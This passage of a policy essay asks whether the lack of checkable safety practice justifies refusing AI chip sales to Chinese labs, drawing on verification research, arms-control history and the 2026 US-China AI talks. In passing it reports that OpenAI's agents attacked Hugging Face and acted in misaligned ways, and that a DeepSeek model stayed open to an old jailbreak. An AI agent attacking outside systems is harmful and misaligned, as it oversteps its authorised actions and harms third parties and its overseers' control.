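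Repeating a job also means handing over its code and data. The two countries would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" and are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and very slow external ones could still serve users but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

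Finally, the inspectors would check the tests. They would need to know that the model they were testing was the one the developer had trained and planned to release. The developer would want to keep the model's parameters secret, and the inspectors might want to keep their questions secret. A trusted execution environment, a protected area in a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, could help with all three needs. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of it, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state.

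Open-weight models are easy to test but hard to monitor after release. Scher and Thiergart see keeping a model inside a closely watched data centre as one promising way to monitor how it is used, but once Moonshot has published a model, nobody can watch every copy.

### Which checks are ready

The table gives the six layers in the Baker paper. The last column describes the position in July 2025.

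| Layer | What it could confirm | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | What a chip has been running | Chips whose design and supplier both sides trust; less secure ones might need replacing | Basic versions are common; versions fit for checking a rival state are not |
| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Equipment in the data centre that both sides have examined | Proposed |
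| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to what the chips did | Sensors in the data centre, plus separate trusted computers to repeat samples | Proposed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any part of the rule | Staff who know about a violation and can report it safely | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Violations of any part of the rule | Permission to question people | Could start soon |
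| National intelligence | Violations of any part of the rule | No cooperation from the other state | Exists |

Baker and colleagues think that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. They outline a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, including various ways to cheat. These outlines are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than a device that skilled attackers have tried and failed to break. Baker and colleagues accept this, and expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They call for pilot programmes and adversarial testing.

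Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the verification approaches they describe need years of research, but they think countries could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to. This is because access can often replace technology. If inspectors can walk through a data centre, they don't need a tamper-proof chip to report from inside it. Governments are least likely to accept the checks that are ready soonest, however, because those checks depend on this kind of access.

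Some of the hardware may have advanced since these works came out. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor can, for example, save snapshots of the chip's memory. Two years have now passed, but the estimate is not evidence that anyone has finished the work.

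Baker and colleagues warn that inspection could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power, especially if a device that monitors chips could also switch them off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action through such devices. They would also limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would include the laboratory that wants 10,000 H200s but exclude most universities and small companies.

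### What a chip count leaves out

If all of this worked, inspectors might be able to report that the laboratory's 10,000 chips were in Hangzhou, that it used 6 million chip-hours to train its latest model, and that the model scored below the danger threshold on twelve agreed tests. The official would know far more than she does now, but she still wouldn't know whether the managers would have delayed the release after a bad result, or how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

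Baker and colleagues write that even if inspectors can prove a model scored below some threshold, somebody still has to work out whether that threshold addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart would prefer a rule based on a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, but they mostly discuss limits on compute because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to use such a rule. They also warn that researchers may still lack good tests for many important properties of a model, even if the testing is perfectly secure.

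Counting compute therefore addresses a slightly different worry from the one in the official's file. Inspectors can roughly estimate how capable a model will be from the size of its training run, but they can infer almost nothing about how careful its developer is. An official who feared China's power could learn a lot from a chip count, while one who feared an accident would learn how large it might be but not much about how likely it was.

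Inspectors could check some kinds of care if the rules required specific actions. For example, a rule could require a laboratory to wait 30 days between the end of testing and release, which inspectors could check by comparing two dates. They could not check a rule that only told the laboratory to "show restraint". They could also confirm that a named safety officer signed each release, although not that she felt free to refuse. Alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues what its developers intend, is much harder to turn into a checkable rule because it concerns what the model will do in situations that nobody has tried.

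Interviews and whistleblowing can reveal more about a company's practices than other checks. An engineer can tell an inspector that managers ignored a test result, for example, which a power meter can't detect. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective and can cover a wide range of claims, including how a company develops its models. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie.

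The more cautious view seems right for China, where few insiders can speak safely even to their own public. Baker and colleagues outline ways to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them, and would keep the programmes narrow and the reports confidential. Still, Beijing would have to let Chinese engineers tell foreigners about violations that Beijing itself might have ordered, and it would probably accept a camera in a data centre more readily.

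### Why a compliant state might refuse inspectors

Even states that intend to keep an agreement often don't welcome inspections that could show they are keeping it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing anything that gives the inspecting side too large an advantage, and sometimes no arrangement can do both.

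Their model has two states, one that could arm in secret and one that wants to prevent it. In this simplified version, with invented numbers, arming means a secret training run. In each period, an attempt leaves the first state worse off by 1 and has a 10% chance of succeeding. Success would leave it better off by 60 than being caught would, so an attempt is worth 5 on average. The second state offers a reward worth 10 for keeping to the deal. The first state loses the reward if the run succeeds, since the result becomes obvious, or if the second state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

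| Arrangement | Chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt | Chance of losing the reward | Reward | Expected loss from cheating | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying only | 30% | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 5 |
| Inspections that leak nothing | 70% | 73% | 10 | 7.3 | 5 |
| Inspections that leak a lot | 70% | 73% | 6 | 4.4 | 5 |
| Inspections that leak a little | 70% | 73% | 9 | 6.6 | 5 |

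With spying alone, the state gains more by cheating than it expects to lose, so the deal fails. The deal would hold if inspections revealed only whether the state is cheating. But if inspectors also learn things that would be worth 4 to their own government in a conflict, that government has to keep 4 more from the deal, or it would do better to break the agreement and use what it knows. This leaves the inspected state a reward of only 6, which makes cheating the better choice again. If the extra information is worth 1 instead of 4, the deal holds.

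In Coe and Vaynman's account, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War although it had nothing to hide. Saddam Hussein's government believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The world therefore remained unsure whether Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and this doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that observers could presume a refusing state was hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Treating refusal as a procedural violation is sensible because it gives states a reason to cooperate. But the Iraqi case makes the presumption look risky, since refusal alone is weak evidence of a secret training run.

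The trade-off may be worse for AI than it was for missiles. An inspector who examines a missile can't take it home, but somebody who obtains a model's parameters can copy the whole product. Inspecting a laboratory's code could also reveal training methods that the other side would like to use. But confirming that a chip is in Hangzhou doesn't require seeing any code. The confidential checks in the two overviews are attempts to reduce the leak from 4 to 1, so they matter politically as well as technically.

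Other scholars have blamed the failure of arms control on domestic politics, since hawks on each side tend to oppose any deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks prevail mainly because the other side refuses inspections strong enough to satisfy them. This may understate the opposition from people who would object whatever the inspectors found, such as an official who refused to sell chips even after a year of successful inspections.

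### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers abroad could pick up underground explosions, but couldn't always tell small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans asked for seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, offered no more than three.

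Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have achieved much alone. If one of 50 unexplained tremors in a year was a bomb, three visits chosen at random would have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If seismologists could first narrow the 50 to ten that included the bomb, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Better evidence from outside the country would therefore have helped far more than four extra visits. The same should be true of data centres, where a tip from an employee or an unusual electricity bill could make a few inspections much more effective.

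The American and Soviet governments never agreed on how many on-site inspections a complete nuclear test ban would require. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them without entering the other's territory, but allowed underground tests to continue. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War arms agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Between the world wars, the most successful limits applied to large warships, whose construction spies could follow. An AI agreement like these would begin with what outsiders can already see, such as very large data centres and published models. However, Baker and colleagues include satellite images among their less robust supplementary checks.

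Later treaties did allow inspectors in, and how well this worked depended on what they had to inspect. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, checking what left. This worked well because missiles are large and the inspectors didn't need to see their designs. AI chips are smaller, but inspectors could count them in much the same way.

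Iraq shows the weakness of checking only what a government declares. International inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites during the 1980s while it pursued a secret weapons programme. After inspectors discovered the programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model agreement in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that choose to accept it. Any AI agreement would face the same difficulty in detecting undeclared chips, and negotiators should address it before a violation comes to light.

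The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. Negotiators spent years on a plan to add them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its companies and its biodefence work. It also doubted that inspectors could tell forbidden research from permitted research, since both use similar equipment. Inspecting an AI developer's safety practices would be more like inspecting biological research than like the missile inspections at Votkinsk. The evidence is in documents, code and people's intentions, and much of it is commercially valuable. The same training run can also produce a useful product or a dangerous one.

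In June 1963, while still disputing inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, the original hotline, which did not require either side to admit inspectors.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with a hotline too. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the meeting, are economic officials, not specialists in testing models.

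Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at their Washington summit later that week. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, they agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House described the outcome in similar terms, but called the technology "super intelligence". The two leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported.

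The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked what counts as an incident. It is unclear whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would qualify.

When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of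 military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be unusually hard to check, because an outsider can see that a missile was launched but not whether an officer considered the decision first.

Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. In Shenzhen that same week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reports. The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to write its own rules, but an agreement to allow foreign inspectors would be hard to reconcile with that approach.

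The follow-up dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful because governments must agree on tests before inspectors can check them, but it would not show either side that the other had tested its models.

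Nothing the two governments are known to have agreed would confirm any developer's safety practice. The incident channel would carry only reports of failures that a government knew about and chose to report. Each government has some information to pass on, because Chinese rules and California's SB 53 both require developers to report certain serious incidents to officials. But OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese hospital instead, Chinese officials might have spent a week asking the US government about the attack before anyone there knew who was responsible.

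An alert would still be useful because an admission of an accident is more believable than a pledge that all is well. The admission is less believable once an attack is under way, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. Records from the agents would help if the other side could verify that they were complete and genuine, so even a hotline, which was meant to work without verification, would work better with some.

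In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China dialogue on AI turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. This would bring the dialogue closer to safety practice and to rules that inspectors could one day check. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

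## Whether unconfirmed safety justifies withholding chips

The official in Washington must decide on the laboratory's application for 10,000 H200s even though nobody is about to inspect the laboratory. According to Premise 5, she should refuse. One attraction of refusing is that it doesn't require Beijing's help, whereas an inspection needs Chinese consent at every stage. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

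Withholding chips also costs the United States fairly little in lost sales while chips are scarce. Amazon expects to run short of compute this year and next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so another customer, usually an American one, would buy the withheld H200s. Supporters of denial see larger benefits in giving American developers time to be careful and giving Washington something to bargain with.

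### How much time a lead buys

In his September essay, Amodei argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if developers used the time to make models reliably follow their intentions. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises him as also saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

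Suppose American developers lead by six months and halve their speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after a year. The Americans make six months' worth of progress in that year, which gives them six extra months for safety work, the same as their original lead. On this arithmetic, an extra year or two for safety work requires a lead of a year or two. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

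A close race could also make everyone less careful. Anthropic expects that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei similarly said that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. A close race has the same effect in the racing model with two hostile teams, because the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

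The arithmetic may overstate the lead the United States needs, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would trail by about twice as much if they couldn't follow American work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

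Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing compute. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China overall, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He thinks the laboratory's advantage might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then match its rival's pace with part of its compute and use some of the rest for safety. The estimate is rough because nobody knows exactly how much extra compute speeds up research.

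These estimates support keeping the existing controls, which help maintain the compute gap. But they weaken the case for much tighter ones, because they suggest that the gap is already large enough for American developers to slow down.

A lead also improves safety only if whoever holds it uses it for that purpose. Trump believes the United States is ahead but still opposes slowing down, and *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". OpenAI was ahead of Chinese developers in the summer of 2026, and its agents still attacked Hugging Face. The pauses that followed were a response to accidents, so they are poor evidence that companies with a lead will use it for safety.

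The lead would matter much less if each country could confirm that the other was slowing down, because they could then slow down together. The lack of verification therefore contributes to this argument for denial. But the official would need to confirm how fast Chinese developers were advancing, rather than how carefully they test their models.

### Whether a lead would bring inspectors in

Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on issues that include AI governance. Inspection would be an obvious request, but leverage works only if Beijing believes it will get something for agreeing.

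Suppose the chips are worth 10 to Beijing, and it would lose secrets worth 4 by letting inspectors in. Beijing should agree to inspections only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Washington will deliver the chips. Given the record, it might doubt that the odds are that good. Feith (2026) recounts in *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony in favour of stronger controls, that the administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December. A government that wants its lead to be "as large as possible", as Amodei recommends, would also be reluctant to trade any of it away.

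Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. This is a better use of leverage than denying chips for its own sake, because Beijing has no reason to agree if Washington intends to carry out the threat either way.

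Beijing has leverage too. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes Jiang Tianjiao as saying that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove its export controls. China can also restrict supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. According to Feith, after Beijing threatened to retaliate, the administration shelved a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed firm.

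H200s may not be a very attractive offer, because Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying them. Feith suggests that some officials there want to make laboratories rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. If so, Washington would have to offer the chips it least wants to sell to get inspectors in.

### A careful developer with a dangerous customer

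Confirming that a rival's AI is safe would address only the fear of accidents. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei makes this point, writing that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies" even if they avoided the risks of losing control. Anthropic says the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also accuses the Communist Party of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents.

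A supporter of denial can reply that the official should add the two risks together because the same chips bring both. That is reasonable, but she should then say how much of her refusal depends on each, and she would need evidence about the military risk. Bauschard objects that Amodei does not explain how a somewhat better model would lead to military dominance, which also requires factories, minerals, engineers and supply lines. An official who skipped that explanation would be treating a possible harm as likely, which is the same mistake as assuming a laboratory is careless because its safety is unconfirmed.

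### What denial does to disclosure

If the official refuses every Chinese laboratory, none of them can win a licence by being more open. Ryan (2026) makes a broader version of this objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, arguing that verification requires visibility where the risks are and that a closed group of friendly states will struggle to get it.

Requests for openness also sound less sincere when they come with a chip ban. After Amodei called for both safety cooperation and tighter controls, China's commerce ministry described his essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

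The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that the American approach upends any progress towards a global safety framework. The evidence for that is mixed. Several Chinese companies have published safety results since the chip controls began in 2022. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Washington issued its rule on remote access on the day Trump left for Asia, yet he and Xi still discussed AI there. The controls have not stopped disclosure or talks altogether, but they haven't rewarded disclosure, since a laboratory that published extensive test logs would face the same rules as one that published nothing.

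### Training on Chinese chips

Denial might also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which would not appear in Nvidia's sales records. Supporters reply that China makes too few of them to matter much:

| Estimate | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output of AI computing power compared with Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 | An analysis cited by Anthropic |
| Huawei's output compared with all American production in 2026 | About 1–2% | The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith |
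| Share of China's AI computing power that will come from American chips by the end of 2027 | About two-thirds | 80,000 Hours |

Anthropic, Feith and the 80,000 Hours episode all say the controls work, and Chinese executives complain about chip shortages. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese chips were weaker and harder to get.

These figures ease the fear of losing the race more than the fear of an unseen accident. The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. Even the lower figure is more than six times the number of chips the laboratory wants, and a B300 is a generation newer than an H200. China could be far behind in total chips and still have enough domestic ones for a large training run that nobody abroad knew about.

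It is less clear that denial causes the move to domestic chips. Feith notes that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles, where it faced no comparable controls, and that its push for self-reliance began before the chip restrictions. Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s supports his argument, because Washington was willing to sell them and Beijing was protecting Huawei from the competition. Approving 10,000 more H200s would probably do little to change Beijing's plans.

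An ordinary sale would not make the laboratory's training easier to monitor either. Once the H200s were in Hangzhou, American officials would know that Nvidia had sold them but not what the laboratory was doing with them. To find out, they would need to attach conditions to the sale, such as location checks or visits.

### Whether scarce chips mean less safety work

Chinese interviewees told Asia Society that restrictions leave less compute for safety testing. They had an interest in saying so, but they could be right. Suppose a proper set of tests takes 100,000 chip-hours, a figure invented for illustration. A laboratory with 10,000 chips would use about 1.4% of its monthly compute on the tests, while one with 500 chips would use 28% and be much more tempted to skip some of them.

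The available evidence is indirect. ChinaTalk writes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. That fits the objection, but a company that is behind also has commercial reasons to hurry. Money could be the tighter limit, because China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

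But plenty of compute has not made American developers reliably careful. xAI, which can buy Nvidia's best chips, got a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, as DeepSeek did. More chips could also increase the danger faster than the precautions. A laboratory that spent 2% of its compute on safety would use 200 of 10,000 new chips for safety work and 9,800 for everything else.

The share of compute that laboratories spent on safety before and after a shortage would be better evidence, but such figures do not seem to be public. Until they are, the objection gives the official a reason to ask about the laboratory's testing budget but little reason to approve the sale. If she took the objection seriously, she could license a small amount of rented compute for testing only, although somebody would have to check that the laboratory used it that way.

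### Denial needs checking too

Refusing the laboratory the H200s is easier than making sure it doesn't get similar chips another way. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total compute. The high figure is more than five times the low one, which suggests how little outsiders know about the trade. Nvidia's B300s recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

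Investigations are slow, too. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singapore police also made on-site checks. In November 2026, The Korea Times reported that US agencies were still investigating.

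The new rule on remote access requires more checks. An exporter is supposed to keep records of how a foreign data centre finds out who owns its customers, and if the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead, as The National Law Review explains. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their use changes.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out compute, and that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers.

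Supporters can fairly reply that it is easier to check who owns chips than whether a developer is showing restraint, and that the checks happen in countries more willing to help than China. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. A control that stops most chips can still slow a developer. Kyle Chan told NDTV that any such restriction would be "a matter of degrees and effort".

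Smuggling weakens the safety argument for withholding chips more than the military one. If smugglers supply a fifth of the chips that China would otherwise have bought, its army is still short of compute. But those chips go to buyers who are willing to use smugglers and shell companies. These buyers are unlikely to be the most careful, and they get the chips without any conditions.

### The same argument in Beijing

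A Chinese official could apply all five premises to OpenAI. She can't download its best models or visit its offices, and she has little reason to trust its promises. Parrack notes that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, so the official also knows of actual failures. Beijing can't withhold leading chips from OpenAI, but Chan points out that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. If doubts about safety justify Washington's refusal to sell chips, they also seem to justify a Chinese refusal to sell those components.

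An American might reply that courts, journalists and former employees make OpenAI easier to check. They do, but what they have revealed so far would not reassure the Chinese official. Anthropic argues instead that democratically elected governments should be responsible for shaping AI. Many readers will agree, but that is an argument about who should hold power, and it would apply equally if every Chinese laboratory had passed an inspection.

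Each side's precautions can also alarm the other. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. This is speculation about decisions nobody has yet faced. Still, a lead meant to allow more time for safety work would allow less if it gave a rival a reason to act early.

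### Four policies compared

The official could recommend at least four general policies on chips:

| Policy | What it assumes | What somebody has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Refusal removes most of the risk, and nothing milder would | Who owns the buyer and where the chips go | Careful laboratories gain nothing by being careful |
| Sell freely | The sale adds little risk, or the buyer would get the compute anyway | Nothing | Bad news arrives after the chips do |
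| Sell on condition of inspection | Inspectors can tell careful laboratories from careless ones, and Beijing will admit them | The laboratory's practice, before and after the sale | The chips stay in China if cooperation ends |
| Restrict dangerous activities, whoever carries them out | States agree on what is dangerous and can see who is doing it | What developers run on their chips in every country, including the United States | It needs the most inspection |

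Selling freely is the policy least suited to unverified safety claims, because it treats a laboratory that might have failed an inspection like one that would have passed. It makes sense if the official thinks the risk is already below the level she will accept, or if she accepts Huang's argument that selling Nvidia chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence would improve safety only if Washington used it to seek concessions.

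Restricting activities is the fairest policy in principle, because a careless American laboratory would face the same rule as a careless Chinese one. Amodei has proposed something like it at home. According to Ryan, a June 2026 essay by Amodei called for independent tests of powerful models and government power to block those that posed unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. For rivals, however, Amodei favours a coalition of democracies that restricts their access to chips.

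The difference is partly practical, because Washington can compel tests in California but not in Hangzhou. Ryan objects that the harm from a biological weapon or a loss of control would spread across the coalition's borders. He accepts that verification is hard and concludes that governments should begin designing it early. Even if he is right, the official still has no activity rule she could enforce on this application.

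Selling chips on condition of inspection falls between these two. The current H200 rule also places conditions on sales, but none of them concerns how the buyer tests its models.

### When refusal is better than a conditional sale

If chips are sold only to laboratories that pass an inspection, a laboratory that fails or declines the inspection gets none. If Beijing forbids all inspections, this policy therefore has the same result as refusing every sale. Refusing every sale is better only if inspections would lead officials to approve sales they should have turned down.

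That could happen because the inspectors miss too much. Suppose she accepts a risk of up to 2%, and the other numbers are as in the worked example. A pass then justifies the sale only if inspectors catch at least 70% of careless laboratories. The inspectors in that example caught 80%, which is enough, but existing methods might catch fewer when inspectors have to judge something like whether a safety team is free to stop a release.

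The laboratory could also change after the chips arrive. A pass lowers the risk to about 1.7%, but Beijing might later order a careful laboratory to drop its safeguards, making it as dangerous as a careless one. If the chance of that order is more than about one in 12, the risk rises back above 2% and she should refuse.

She could reduce this second problem by licensing the chips in batches of 1,000, with an inspection before each. Renting would be better still, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, while nobody can recall chips once they are in Hangzhou. The remote-access rule restricts this kind of access through licences, to which BIS could attach safety conditions.

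Both of these reasons for refusing assume that refusal would keep most of the compute out of the laboratory's reach. If the laboratory could easily rent or smuggle most of what it wanted, refusing would give up the inspection without preventing much training. The verification gap therefore favours denial when refusal would be effective and either the inspections are too weak or nobody could withdraw the chips after a breach. If the official would refuse even with good inspections and revocable access, she is refusing for some reason other than the verification gap.

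Unlike denial or free sale, a conditional offer may encourage laboratories to be more careful. If one in five careless laboratories became careful in order to qualify, the risk after a pass would fall from 1.7% to about 1.5%. This depends on laboratories believing that a pass would get them the chips.

With no inspectors available at the end of 2026, an official with a 2% limit would refuse the H200s under either policy. But under a conditional policy, her letter would list the tests, records and access that would change her decision. If the laboratory then got Beijing's permission and applied again, she would have learned more about it than she could from its original statement.

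## Why people support withholding chips from Chinese developers

Many of the politicians, executives and voters who support withholding chips would probably still oppose the sale if the laboratory passed an inspection, though the official with the 2% limit would approve it. Advocates of the controls write far more about Chinese power than about Chinese laboratories' safety practices, and the US government has not asked about those practices when it has agreed to sell chips. But nobody seems to have asked people directly what they would want if inspectors had confirmed a Chinese laboratory's safety claims.

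### What it means for the gap to drive support

People may support withholding chips from Chinese developers partly because outsiders cannot verify the developers' safety claims. This accounts for however much support would fall if outsiders confirmed that the developers were careful. For example, if 70 people in 100 want to withhold chips today, and 55 still would after such a confirmation, the lack of verification accounts for 15 of them.

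At least four things could lead someone to support denial:

- the gap itself, meaning discomfort with a laboratory that nobody has checked
- evidence of poor practice, such as DeepSeek's release of a model that an old public jailbreak still worked on
- fear of the Chinese state's military and political power
- commercial interest, for example in keeping a competitor short of chips

Missing evidence about a laboratory's safety is easy to confuse with evidence of poor practice, because a good inspection report would help with both. Someone who had read about the DeepSeek jailbreak and someone who had read nothing might both change their minds about withholding chips after such a report, but only the second was reacting to missing evidence. To separate the two reasons, a researcher would have to ask people about an uninspected laboratory with no known failings.

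People can also have more than one reason that would be enough by itself. Suppose the 70 supporters divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Why they support denial | People | Would they still support it if safety were confirmed? | Would they still support it if they stopped fearing Chinese power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed safety only | 15 | No | Yes |
| Chinese power only | 20 | Yes | No |
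| Either would be enough | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Something else | 10 | Yes | Yes |

Confirming that the developers' AI is safe would reduce support for withholding chips from 70 people to 55, and ending the fear of Chinese power would reduce it to 50. Doing both would reduce it to 10, because 25 people have both concerns and either one is enough to keep them in support. So if confirming safety had little effect on support, that would mean it couldn't change the policy by itself, but many people might still care about safety.

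### Reasons in the rules and bills

When BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, it said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. It did not mention accidents at Chinese laboratories or how they tested their models.

The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" of January 2025 extended the controls to most of the world. The White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, hack other countries or carry out mass surveillance. The rule required some foreign data-centre operators to meet security standards, one part of safety practice, before they could import large numbers of chips. But Chinese companies could not qualify, however good their security was. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May, according to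 Feith. The current H200 rule has no known condition on how buyers test their models either.

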